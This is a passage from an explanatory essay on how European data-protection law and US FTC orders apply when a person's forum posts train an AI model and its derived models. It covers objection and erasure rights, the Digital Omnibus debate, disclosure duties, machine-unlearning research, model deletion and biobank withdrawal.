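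**Model A.** The company must respond to her objection, but it may know her only as one nickname among millions. Under Article 11, a controller that doesn't need to identify people doesn't have to collect extra information just to answer their requests. The EDPB notes in its web scraping draft that such a controller is excused from the rights in Articles 15 to 20, including access and erasure, unless the person supplies identifying information. Article 21, the right to object, is not on that list, but Article 12(2) lets a controller refuse an objection too if it shows that it can't identify the person.

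Ana would therefore have to send her nickname and links to her posts, and perhaps prove that the account is hers by posting a code there. A company that had known only her nickname could then link her email address to her rare illness. If her objection succeeds, the company must leave her posts out of its next training run. If Model A still contains her data, the company must also stop using the model in ways that process that data.

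**Model B.** The questions already exist when Ana objects. Article 19 requires a controller to notify the recipients of personal data when it erases, corrects or restricts that data, but an objection alone doesn't trigger this duty. However, Article 18 lets Ana ask the company to restrict its use of her data while it considers her objection. The company must then notify the recipients, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

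However, Model B's developer is a recipient only if it received personal data. If the April questions contain nothing about Ana, the company has nobody to notify. If one of them repeats her history, the developer is processing her data and she can object directly to the developer. But the developer has never seen her nickname, so she would have to point to the invented patient who resembles her, and she probably can't see the training set.

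Withdrawing consent may reach more parties than objecting does. In *Proximus* (2022), a subscriber asked a Belgian telephone company to remove his details from its directories. The CJEU held that when several controllers rely on the same consent, a person can withdraw it by contacting any one of them, and that controller must inform the others. If the forum, the company and Model B's developer all relied on the consent Ana gave by ticking a box, one message to the forum should be enough to withdraw it for all three. But the withdrawal would affect only what they do with her personal data.

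With Model C, the forum has to act on Ana's objection because it counts the members. It knows her nickname and can leave her out of next year's table. Under a special rule for statistics, it could refuse if it needed the data for a task in the public interest, but that would be hard to argue for a table it sells. The developer has only the published figures, so it can't tell that Ana exists and has no data of hers to stop using.

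Model D's developer has Model A's answers about blood tests and insurers, and nothing in them identifies her. If the company later retrained Model A without her posts, Model D would stay the same until its developer collected new answers and retrained it, which the GDPR would not require.

Stored synthetic text can also undo a successful objection. The company could leave Ana's posts out of the next Model A but include the April questions in its training data. Some of her influence would then return, even though the company had not used her posts again.

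### Settings, crawlers and lists

Ana doesn't have to start with a legal letter, because developers and websites offer simpler tools. They differ mainly in who can use them.

| Tool | Who can use it | What it stops | Does it cover synthetic text made earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account settings | The account holder | Future training on that person's chats or posts on the service | No |
| robots.txt | The website's owner | Future visits by crawlers that obey it | No |
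| Opt-out list | People the developer can match to their posts | Collection from the sites they name | The EDPB's draft doesn't address this |
| Copyright reservation | The copyright holder | Copying for commercial text and data mining | Only if the text copies protected wording |

Opt-out settings in chatbots mostly cover what users type. Turning off ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting keeps new conversations out of training. In 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer products whether it could train on their chats. It explained that users who agreed and later changed their minds could stop future use of their chats, but that their data would stay in models already trained and in training already under way. Neither setting affects Ana's posts on a forum that another company copied.

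Meta's approach is closer to her case, because Meta both hosts people's posts and trains models on them. It gave European adults a form for objecting before it began training on their public posts in May 2025. The form applied to the posts themselves, and Meta did not extend it to text a model might generate after learning from them.

A robots.txt file lists which automated visitors may read which parts of a website. The forum's owner could name GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data, and add the line "Disallow: /" to ask it to stay off the whole site. To exclude other crawlers, the owner would have to name each one or add a rule covering them all. Crawlers can technically ignore the file, but the EDPB would have developers exclude sites that clearly oppose scraping, as part of their duty to collect no more personal data than they need.

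Ana can't edit this file herself. A ban also doesn't remove older copies, including those in public archives such as Common Crawl, which many developers use. If someone published Model A's questions on another website, that website's file would apply to them, not the forum's.

An opt-out list would let Ana object herself. In paragraph 66(f) of its draft, the EDPB suggests that developers let people object before collection by providing information that identifies them on particular websites. It presents this as an extra measure that can help a developer pass the weighing of interests, so developers don't have to offer it. The list would also miss other members' posts that mention her, and it would itself be sensitive because it would link people to a patient forum.

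Ana would have to find each developer's list separately. The EDPB recommends that developers publish a searchable list of the page addresses they scraped, with the dates. It also recommends that developers who bought a scraped dataset provide a way to contact the original collector. These recommendations would help her find Model A and other models trained on copies of the forum, but they don't extend to a developer that received only synthetic text.

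The fourth tool comes from the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Article 4 lets rights holders opt out by reserving this use, which they should do in a machine-readable form for online material. Research organisations have a separate exception that applies even when rights holders have opted out. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must have a policy for finding and respecting reservations.

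Ana probably owns the copyright in her longer posts, but the forum controls the pages where a crawler would look for a reservation. Copyright protects her wording, not the facts, so anyone may write that a patient waited nine years for a diagnosis. If Model A repeated several of her sentences in the artificial questions, she could have a claim over that text, but she would have no such claim over a general pattern learned from her posts. In November 2025, a Munich court held that the mining exception did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised.

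A reservation can also affect data protection. In one example, the EDPB considers that the weighing of interests may generally favour a developer that uses only text people have manifestly made public, leaves out works whose owners have reserved their rights, and adds several safeguards against memorisation and misuse. Ignoring the forum's reservation would therefore weaken the company's case for relying on legitimate interest.

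### The Digital Omnibus

EU lawmakers are now debating how much of the right to object should remain when developers train AI. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would narrow the definition of personal data and add an Article 88c to the GDPR confirming that developers can rely on legitimate interest to build and run AI. In return, people would have an "unconditional right to object", in the words of a note by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states. Under that right, Ana would not have needed to give reasons, and the company could not have overridden her objection.

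The member states changed their minds about this article more than once in 2026. Their first compromise text dropped the new definition of personal data. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed that change in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In the second text, dated 15 April, the member states also rejected Article 88c. Agence Europe (2026) pointed out that this went further than the EDPB and the EDPS, which had supported the idea if lawmakers added safeguards. Denmark complained in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that without the article it was hard to see any real simplification for AI. According to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*, the Council took the package off its agenda at the end of June after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time.

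Ireland, then chairing the Council's meetings, brought the article back in September as Article 88bis. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by European teachers' unions, objected that the leaked draft had dropped the Commission's safeguards, including the right to object. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that by early October the negotiators had added a reference to the existing right to object in Article 21.

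The Council agreed its position on 21 October and published it the next day as document ST 14756/2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, though not all of them wanted stronger privacy rules. Estonia had opposed singling out AI in a law meant to apply to every technology, and Germany had pushed harder than anyone to loosen the rules further.

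Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes the main points of the agreed text:

- Developers may process personal data to build and run AI on the ground of legitimate interest, without consent. They must still weigh that interest against the interests of the people concerned.
- Safeguards and the Article 21 right to object apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal ground.
- Health data and other sensitive data may remain in training data only incidentally. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties.
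- The definition of personal data stays the same. Under a new Article 25a, however, data with names replaced by codes is not personal for a recipient who can't identify the people in it. It becomes personal again if that recipient passes it to someone who can.

For Ana, the Council's right to object is weaker than the Commission's, because she would again need reasons and the company could try to override them. Article 25a could also leave her with fewer companies to object to. If the forum sent coded posts to a laboratory that couldn't trace them to her, she would have no right to object to the laboratory's use of them. The rule on health data would help her more. As under the EDPB's draft, deliberately copying a patient forum would not count as incidental, and a company that later found details of her illness in Model A would have to keep them out of the questions it sends to Model B's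 developer.

The harshest criticism comes from *AI* (2026) by noyb, a Vienna-based privacy group led by the lawyer Max Schrems. The group calls the agreement "digital expropriation". It reads Article 88bis as automatically making any use of personal data in the context of AI lawful, including old chats and the data of people who were never customers of an AI company. It also argues that the reference to Article 21 adds nothing, since the right to object would apply anyway.

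On the first point, noyb probably goes too far, because the article refers to the existing ground of legitimate interest, which includes the weighing of interests. ETUCE has a more convincing version of the complaint, fearing that a law which names AI development as a legitimate interest will create a presumption in favour of AI development and tilt the weighing towards companies in every case. On the second point, noyb is nearly right. Article 21 currently covers only legitimate interest and public tasks, so on Cornelißen's account the reference would extend it to other grounds, such as a contract. Developers that scrape the web mostly rely on legitimate interest, so people like Ana would gain little.

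Supporters of the Commission's Article 88c say that companies need legal certainty. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the regulation think tank CERRE, counts the article as a genuine gain because uncertainty about the legal ground had held back AI development in Europe. Aura Salla, a conservative member of the European Parliament, argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. The EDPB already accepts legitimate interest as a possible ground for training, so the gain in certainty may be modest. But its guidelines don't bind courts as a regulation would.

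The Parliament has yet to take a position and expects to settle one in February 2027. It can then begin negotiating with the Council and the Commission, so any part of the text may still change. Salla shares responsibility for the file with Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat who says she will not compromise on data protection. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), their joint draft report from June largely keeps the GDPR's safeguards for people's rights. In October, they were working through more than 1,500 amendments.

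In both the Commission's and the Council's versions, the right to object applies to the processing of personal data, so neither would let Ana stop a developer that holds none of her data.

### Finding a derived model

Ana can't object to a developer she has never heard of. Two disclosure rules require developers to say something about synthetic data, which might help her find Model B.

Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training content, using a template the Commission issued in July 2025. The template has a section on synthetic data generated by or for the developer, including through distillation. The developer must name any general-purpose model on the market that produced the data and describe any other models it used, including its own unreleased ones. For scraped data, it must list the top 10 per cent of internet domains by the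 amount of content collected, with a shorter list for small companies.

If Ana found her forum in Model A's list, she could search other developers' summaries for Model A's name. She would then have to search for Model B's name to find a model trained on its outputs. The search could fail at any step, because a developer that downloads a ready-made synthetic dataset may list only the dataset, and developers don't need to publish summaries for models released before August 2025 until August 2027.

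Model B might not need a summary. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a model counts as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ calculations. A common estimate of the calculations used in training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If Model B had seven billion parameters and the 100,000 items averaged 500 tokens each, one pass through them would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ calculations. The threshold is nearly 50,000 times higher.

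California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, has no such threshold. It applies to generative AI systems made available to Californians since 2022, including substantially modified versions of existing systems, with exceptions for uses such as national security. Developers must publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the datasets' sources or owners, and state whether they used synthetic data generation during development. They don't have to name the model that generated the data. So Model B's developer could comply by stating that it used synthetic patient questions, and Ana still wouldn't know that the questions came from Model A.

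The Californian law is more useful for Model C, because developers must also disclose whether their datasets include aggregate consumer information. Ana might be able to use this and the names of the sources to find a model trained on the forum's table. She could then ask the forum to leave her out of its next table, but she would have no personal data in Model C to object to.

For Model B, she could test a suspicion with a method such as SCOUT, which compares a model's writing with that of models it may have learned from. If the writing matched Model A's, she would know which developer to write to. She would still need evidence that Model B, or the questions it learned from, contained something about her before that developer had to stop anything.

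## Erasure: unlearning, retraining and the deletion of models

An objection can keep Ana's posts out of the company's next model, but Model A has already learned from them. Deleting the posts from the company's copy of the forum would not change Model A's weights. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data.

### Removing data, removing its effects and blocking outputs

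Exact unlearning means retraining the model from scratch without the person's data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that this produces a new model, because a developer can leave an example out of the dataset before training but can't remove it from the weights afterwards.

Some methods require less retraining. The company could divide its data into 20 parts, put all of Ana's posts in one of them, train a separate model on each part and combine their predictions. To erase her posts, it would retrain only the model that used them. This gives the same guarantee as retraining everything from scratch, but the company has to set it up before it trains anything, and each model learns from much less data. Bogen and colleagues note that such methods are not yet widely usable for generative AI.

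Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead. In one common method, gradient difference, the developer runs training backwards on the data to forget, which raises the model's loss on that data, while training normally on other data so that the model keeps its abilities. If training on Ana's sentence had raised the probability of "frozen" from 0.02 to 0.2, the method would lower it again. But if it lowered the probability too far, say to 0.0001, someone might notice that the word was unusually unlikely and work out what the company had tried to erase.

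Output suppression leaves the information in the model and tries to stop the model from revealing it. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, or place a filter between the model and its users. Bogen and colleagues think this arguably has nothing to do with unlearning, although most methods called "unlearning" for generative AI work this way.

A company can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. Suppose it retrains Model A without any of Ana's posts. Another member's reply, "Nine years is a terrible wait, Ana," may still be in the data. Even if the company removes the replies too, a user could enter her age, region and illness, and the model could guess the rest from similar patients. Bogen and colleagues give a similar example, in which a retrained model reveals someone's health status. They also describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly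 licensed pictures. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because some people's own photographs showed the character.

The EDPB's draft test of anonymity compares a model with one retrained without anything that relates to Ana. Anything the retrained model can still infer about her is therefore outside her right to erasure, which may not satisfy her if the inference is correct.

A filter that stops Model A from reproducing Ana's story needs some record of the story to recognise it. To protect her in Model B, the company would have to send that record to Model B's developer, who may never have heard of her. Anyone who can download the model's weights can run it without the filter.

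It is also unclear how much to remove. Bogen and colleagues ask whether an erasure request should cover family photographs, or photographs with the person in the background. On the forum, removing everything about Ana means removing parts of other people's posts. If 40 members supplied most of Model A's training data about the illness, a broad removal could also make the model's answers worse for the other 39.

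### Whether approximate methods remove or hide information

Developers usually test unlearning by prompting the model to see whether it still produces the unwanted material. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can pass such a test perfectly and still retain much of what it was meant to forget.

Researchers trained a small language model, with 100 million parameters, on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. For comparison, they trained a second model of the same design on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs in both languages matched the English-only model's almost exactly. Anyone who tested those outputs would have concluded that the bilingual model had forgotten Korean.

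The researchers then trained both models on Korean text for 500 steps. The bilingual model recovered its Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. They found the same pattern when the skills to forget were multiplication and division. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same English-only outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Since all three had behaved alike before the extra training, the difference must have been in the weights.

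This experiment tested approximate unlearning under the most favorable conditions, because the researchers had a perfect model to imitate. In practice, developers have no such model and rely on methods like gradient difference. Lee and colleagues tested that method and two others, one that trains the model to assign equal probability to every possible next token when it processes the material to be forgotten, and one that scrambles the model's internal activations on that material. Models treated with any of the three quickly relearned the material.

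Quick relearning does not prove that anyone could recover a person's story from the weights. The bilingual model may have kept general features that make Korean easier to learn without keeping any single Korean document. For Ana, a more relevant experiment would erase one member's posts, train the model further on other members' posts and check whether the erased posts came back. Lee and colleagues tested the removal of abilities learned from half of the language model's training data, which is very different from removing a few posts among trillions of tokens. Their results do show that a company can't prove erasure by pointing to clean outputs.

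They also found that they could make the removal last by distilling each treated model, as a teacher, into a student that started with random weights. The student kept the wanted abilities and relearned the unwanted ones much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the material. The quality of the teacher seemed to matter. In arithmetic, the teacher made by scrambling activations had 62 per cent accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8 per cent on the skills to forget, compared with 80 and 1.3 per cent for the teacher made by the method that makes the model unsure. The student distilled from the scrambled teacher was also less resistant to relearning.

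Training a student from nothing is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the treated model and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, shrinks every weight and adds random noise:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × treated weights + α × β × noise

An α of 0 leaves the old model unchanged, and values closer to 1 leave less of it intact. The damaged model then learns from the treated one until the two behave alike again. A higher α makes the removal more durable, but the repair takes longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 per cent as much computing.

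That is not much of a saving for one person's data. UNDO is attractive mainly because a developer has to label only about 0.01 per cent of the training data, which helps when the target is something like knowledge of weapons, scattered across millions of documents, but Ana's own posts are easy to find by her nickname. Lee and colleagues also distilled their models on the original, unsorted training text, so the company would have to change the procedure to avoid running Ana's posts through a model again.

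### Seven models for one request

Changing Model A does not change the students already trained from it, so Lee and colleagues' result helps only with students trained after the unlearning. Those students should also start from random weights, because a student that starts as a copy of the old Model A may keep whatever the unlearning failed to remove.

To erase Ana's influence exactly, the developers would have to repeat the whole chain without her posts, just as they would to measure it. If Model A has two students and each of those has two students of its own, one request means training seven models and making six new sets of training data. If every model has k students and there are n generations after Model A, the number of models is:

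1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ

Five generations with two students each come to 63 models.

Retraining the whole chain takes less computing than one might expect from the number of models, because students are usually smaller than their teachers. If training Model A takes 100 units of computing, each of its students 10 and each of their students 1, retraining them all takes 124 units, mostly for Model A. The company can also handle erasure requests in batches. If 300 people ask for erasure over three months, it can remove all their data and retrain once.

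Coordination is a bigger obstacle. The three generations have to be retrained in order, so the last developers can't start until the others have finished. Each developer needs its old prompts, filters and settings. If each of the six has a 90 per cent chance of still having them, there is only a 53 per cent chance that all six do. If a developer has closed down or refuses to take part, every model that depends on its own is left without new training data.

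Ana also could not check the result by comparing the old Model B with the new one, because chance alone would make them differ. She would have to rely on records showing that each developer had done its part.

Dividing Model A's data into parts also doesn't prevent full retraining of Model B if Model B learned from the combined answers of 20 part-models. The part-model trained on Ana's posts affected every answer, so removing her influence means retraining all of Model B. *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning For Distillation* (2025) proposes dividing the student as well, so that each part of the teacher teaches only its own part of the student. Replacing one part of Model A would then require replacing only the matching part of Model B. Both developers would have to plan for this from the start, which is realistic inside one company but much less so between unrelated developers.

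Ana has an easier option if she cares more about removing her story than removing her influence. Suppose three of the 100,000 questions repeat details of her case. Model B's developer could delete those three and retrain Model B on the other 99,997, without waiting for a new Model A. Her faint effect on the remaining questions would remain, but nobody could learn anything about her from it.

### What the GDPR requires

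Ana's right to erasure under Article 17 of the GDPR covers only personal data, so it supports the route that takes less work, not a full repetition of the chain. It also does not normally cover last year's symptom table, so the forum can delete her posts and keep the table's entry of 13 reports of numb hands among 40 members.

Whether Article 17 covers the weights of a model like Model A is less settled. Bogen and colleagues write that computer scientists often assume it does, though lawyers still debate the point. Bogen and colleagues consider it extreme to read Article 17 as requiring a company to destroy a whole model because one person asked. But given the EDPB's 2024 opinion, a company can't answer an erasure request simply by saying that weights are only numbers.

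In paragraph 60 of its draft on web scraping, the EDPB states that, with current technology, "personal data cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training. It lists this among the consequences for the people whose data a company scrapes. The more serious those consequences are, the less likely it is that the company can rely on legitimate interest. Companies therefore have reason to be cautious before training, and the difficulty of erasure is a poor excuse for failing to delete data later.

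Paragraph 74 covers health data and other sensitive data that a scraper collects by accident. Developers should delete such data from their datasets as soon as they find it, including when a person's request plausibly indicates that it is there. If the finished system reveals sensitive data, developers should act immediately, for example by strengthening their filters, and consider unlearning in the longer term. The board adds that unlearning may become an alternative to filters or retraining if algorithms can guarantee deletion. On Lee and colleagues' evidence, ordinary approximate methods cannot yet do so.

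European law already accepts suppression in one setting. In 2019, as Bogen and colleagues recount, the CJEU required Google to keep certain links out of searches for a person's name in the EU's member states, without necessarily deleting the underlying data. The comparison with AI is imperfect because Google runs its own index and can keep hiding a link. If the company behind Model A has published the model's weights, it has no such control over the copies.

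Erasure, unlike an objection alone, triggers the duty in Article 19 to notify recipients of the data. Ana can also ask the company who those recipients were, which could save her much of the searching described in the last section. But a developer who received only invented questions that contain nothing about her won't be on the list. A recipient that gets the notice then has to decide whether it must erase the data too.

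Ana might do better to start with the forum. If a controller has made personal data public and has to erase it, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps to tell others processing the data that the person wants their copies erased. What is reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost. If the forum knows that the company copied its pages, one request from Ana could lead it to notify the company. Neither article requires anyone to notify the developers of models that learned from Model A's general answers.

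Deadlines are tight for a company that intends to retrain. Under the GDPR, it has one month to respond to a request, or three if the request is complex. Bogen and colleagues give California's limit as 45 days, extendable to 90. Repeating three generations of training could easily take longer.

### Model deletion in the United States

Since 2019 the FTC has sometimes made companies destroy models as well as data, which is further than European authorities usually go. Model deletion is also called algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with making a wrongdoer hand over its profits.

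The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, gave the company 90 days to destroy any "Affected Work Product" and confirm this in a sworn statement. That term covers models and algorithms "developed in whole or in part using" biometric information, such as images of faces, that Everalbum had collected from the app's users. Everalbum could keep the numerical description of a user's face if that user expressly agreed in time, but the duty to destroy models had no exception for consent. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations.

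The FTC used almost the same definition against Kurbo, a children's weight-loss app owned by WW, formerly Weight Watchers. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes the definition, which covers models developed "in whole or in part" with personal information from children who used the app. According to the FTC (2022), the companies could keep the children's data itself if they later got parental consent.

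Suppose the FTC made such an order against the company that copied Ana's forum. Model A would clearly have to be deleted. A lawyer could argue that Model B must be deleted too, because the company used the posts to develop Model A and used Model A to develop Model B. But the company could answer that it used only invented questions, not the posts, to develop Model B. The phrase "in part" doesn't settle this, because it refers to how much of the data was tainted, not to how many steps lie between the data and the model.

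The definition also leaves out the 100,000 questions, which are neither models nor algorithms. The company could delete Model A, keep the questions and train a new model on them. The FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data, left less room for this. It covered any information or work product that "originated, in whole or in part, from" the data. Margot Kaminski quotes the order in a 2025 article for Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship. The artificial questions originated at least partly from the forum, and Model B originated from the questions. The order's wording would therefore better serve a regulator that wants to reach derived models.

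Orders also bind only certain people. Everalbum's order applied to the company, its successors and staff, and anyone acting with it who knew about the order. Such an order would not stop an independent developer of Model B from continuing.

Under a settlement announced in December 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete the images from its face recognition system and any algorithms or other products developed from them. According to the FTC, it also had to direct third parties to do the same. Kaminski describes these third parties as those that had received the data from Rite Aid, so a firm that had received only a model's outputs would probably fall outside that group.

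The FTC may be losing interest in deletion as a remedy. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid and its parent, Match Group, over photographs that OkCupid had given to Clarifai, a face recognition company, in 2014. Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026) reports that the order bars the companies from misrepresenting how they collect and share personal data. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* points out that the order requires no payment or deletion, and quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem".

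The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified the deletion to the FTC in April and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos. Clarifai said it had not shared the data with third parties, but it did not say how long it had used the models. Twelve years was enough time for other models to be derived from them, and it remains unknown whether anything derived from them survives elsewhere.

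### Proportion and deterrence

Destroying models because of one person's data seems far out of proportion to that person's influence. Most of what the six models descended from Model A can do came from other people's writing, and everyone who uses them would lose them, including patients who rely on their answers.

Legal scholars raise a similar objection to the FTC's orders. In *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) accepts that model deletion can deter companies and stop continuing harm, but thinks it has a serious flaw. As Kaminski explains, he calls the current practice a "no bad bytes" rule because a small amount of unlawful data is enough to require deleting the whole model, wherever its value came from. He argues that in the largest language models, the unlawful data may contribute too little to justify deletion. Christina Lee, whose work Kaminski also reviews, adds that deletion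 can miss the wrongdoer and harm innocent firms that built on its model. This risk grows with each generation of derived models.

The case for deletion rests on deterrence. Suppose copying the forum unlawfully earns the company €2 million and regulators discover one in five such cases. Only a penalty above €10 million would deter a company that cares only about money. Fines may not be available, as the OkCupid settlement shows, and US courts have trouble putting a price on a loss of privacy. Deletion avoids both problems, but it will deter very little if the company can keep the model's descendants. If Model A is worth €20 million and the company has already distilled it into a model that keeps 90% of its value, losing Model A costs only €2 million.

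Deletion orders also encourage companies to keep good records. Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told CyberScoop that a company that hasn't tracked which data went into which models may have to delete more of them. An order that covered descendants would give developers a reason to record where their synthetic data came from, and Ana would need those records to follow the chain.

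Even so, deletion is a crude penalty. The company loses whatever the model is worth, which might be €1 million or €500 million and bears little relation to what the company did to the forum. Wilf-Townsend proposes that courts consider how much of a model's value came from unlawful data, how blameworthy the company was, what hardship deletion would cause and whether filters or unlearning would be enough. Kaminski replies that working out the share of value could bring back the difficulties that made deletion attractive. The evidence on attribution supports her when the data comes from one person, but a court would have a better chance of estimating what a whole forum contributed.

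The two arguments apply to different situations. The objection about proportion is right about a single request, because if Ana asks for erasure and Model B contains nothing about her, destroying it would gain her almost nothing. The deterrence argument concerns a company that took 10,000 people's health records without permission and then moved what it had learned into a new model. In that case, the fair comparison is with the influence of the whole forum, and an order covering Model A, the stored questions and any student model the company owns seems proportionate.

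An independent developer who bought the questions in good faith deserves milder treatment. Christina Lee thinks some of the FTC's orders resemble product recalls more than disgorgement, and recalls range from warning labels and small repairs to taking a product off the market. Model B's developer could be required to test for personal histories, remove any it finds and retrain the model without them, and to delete the model only if that failed.

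### Withdrawal from a biobank

Biobanks have dealt with a similar problem for longer than AI companies have, and they usually don't undo finished research. A participant in UK Biobank, which holds health data and samples from half a million people, can withdraw completely. UK Biobank then destroys the person's stored samples, as far as it can trace them, and stops making their data available for new research. It also tells researchers who already have the data to leave that person out of future analyses. But it warns participants that it can't remove their data from completed analyses.

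Few people find this unfair. A published finding that a gene raises the risk of heart disease rests on data from thousands of participants and reveals nothing about any one of them. Recalculating it after each withdrawal would take a lot of work and almost never change the conclusion. Models C and D look much like such findings, so the same reasoning supports leaving them in place.

Model A is harder to classify. If it can reproduce Ana's posts, it is closer to a stored sample than to a published finding, because someone can still extract her data from it. The artificial questions are also like a sample if they repeat her story. A biobank would not treat having already used a sample as a reason to keep it.

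Biobank participants also learn about these limits before they give blood, so they can decline if they don't want some uses to be permanent. Ana couldn't make that choice because the company never told her that it was copying the forum, let alone that other models might learn from the result.
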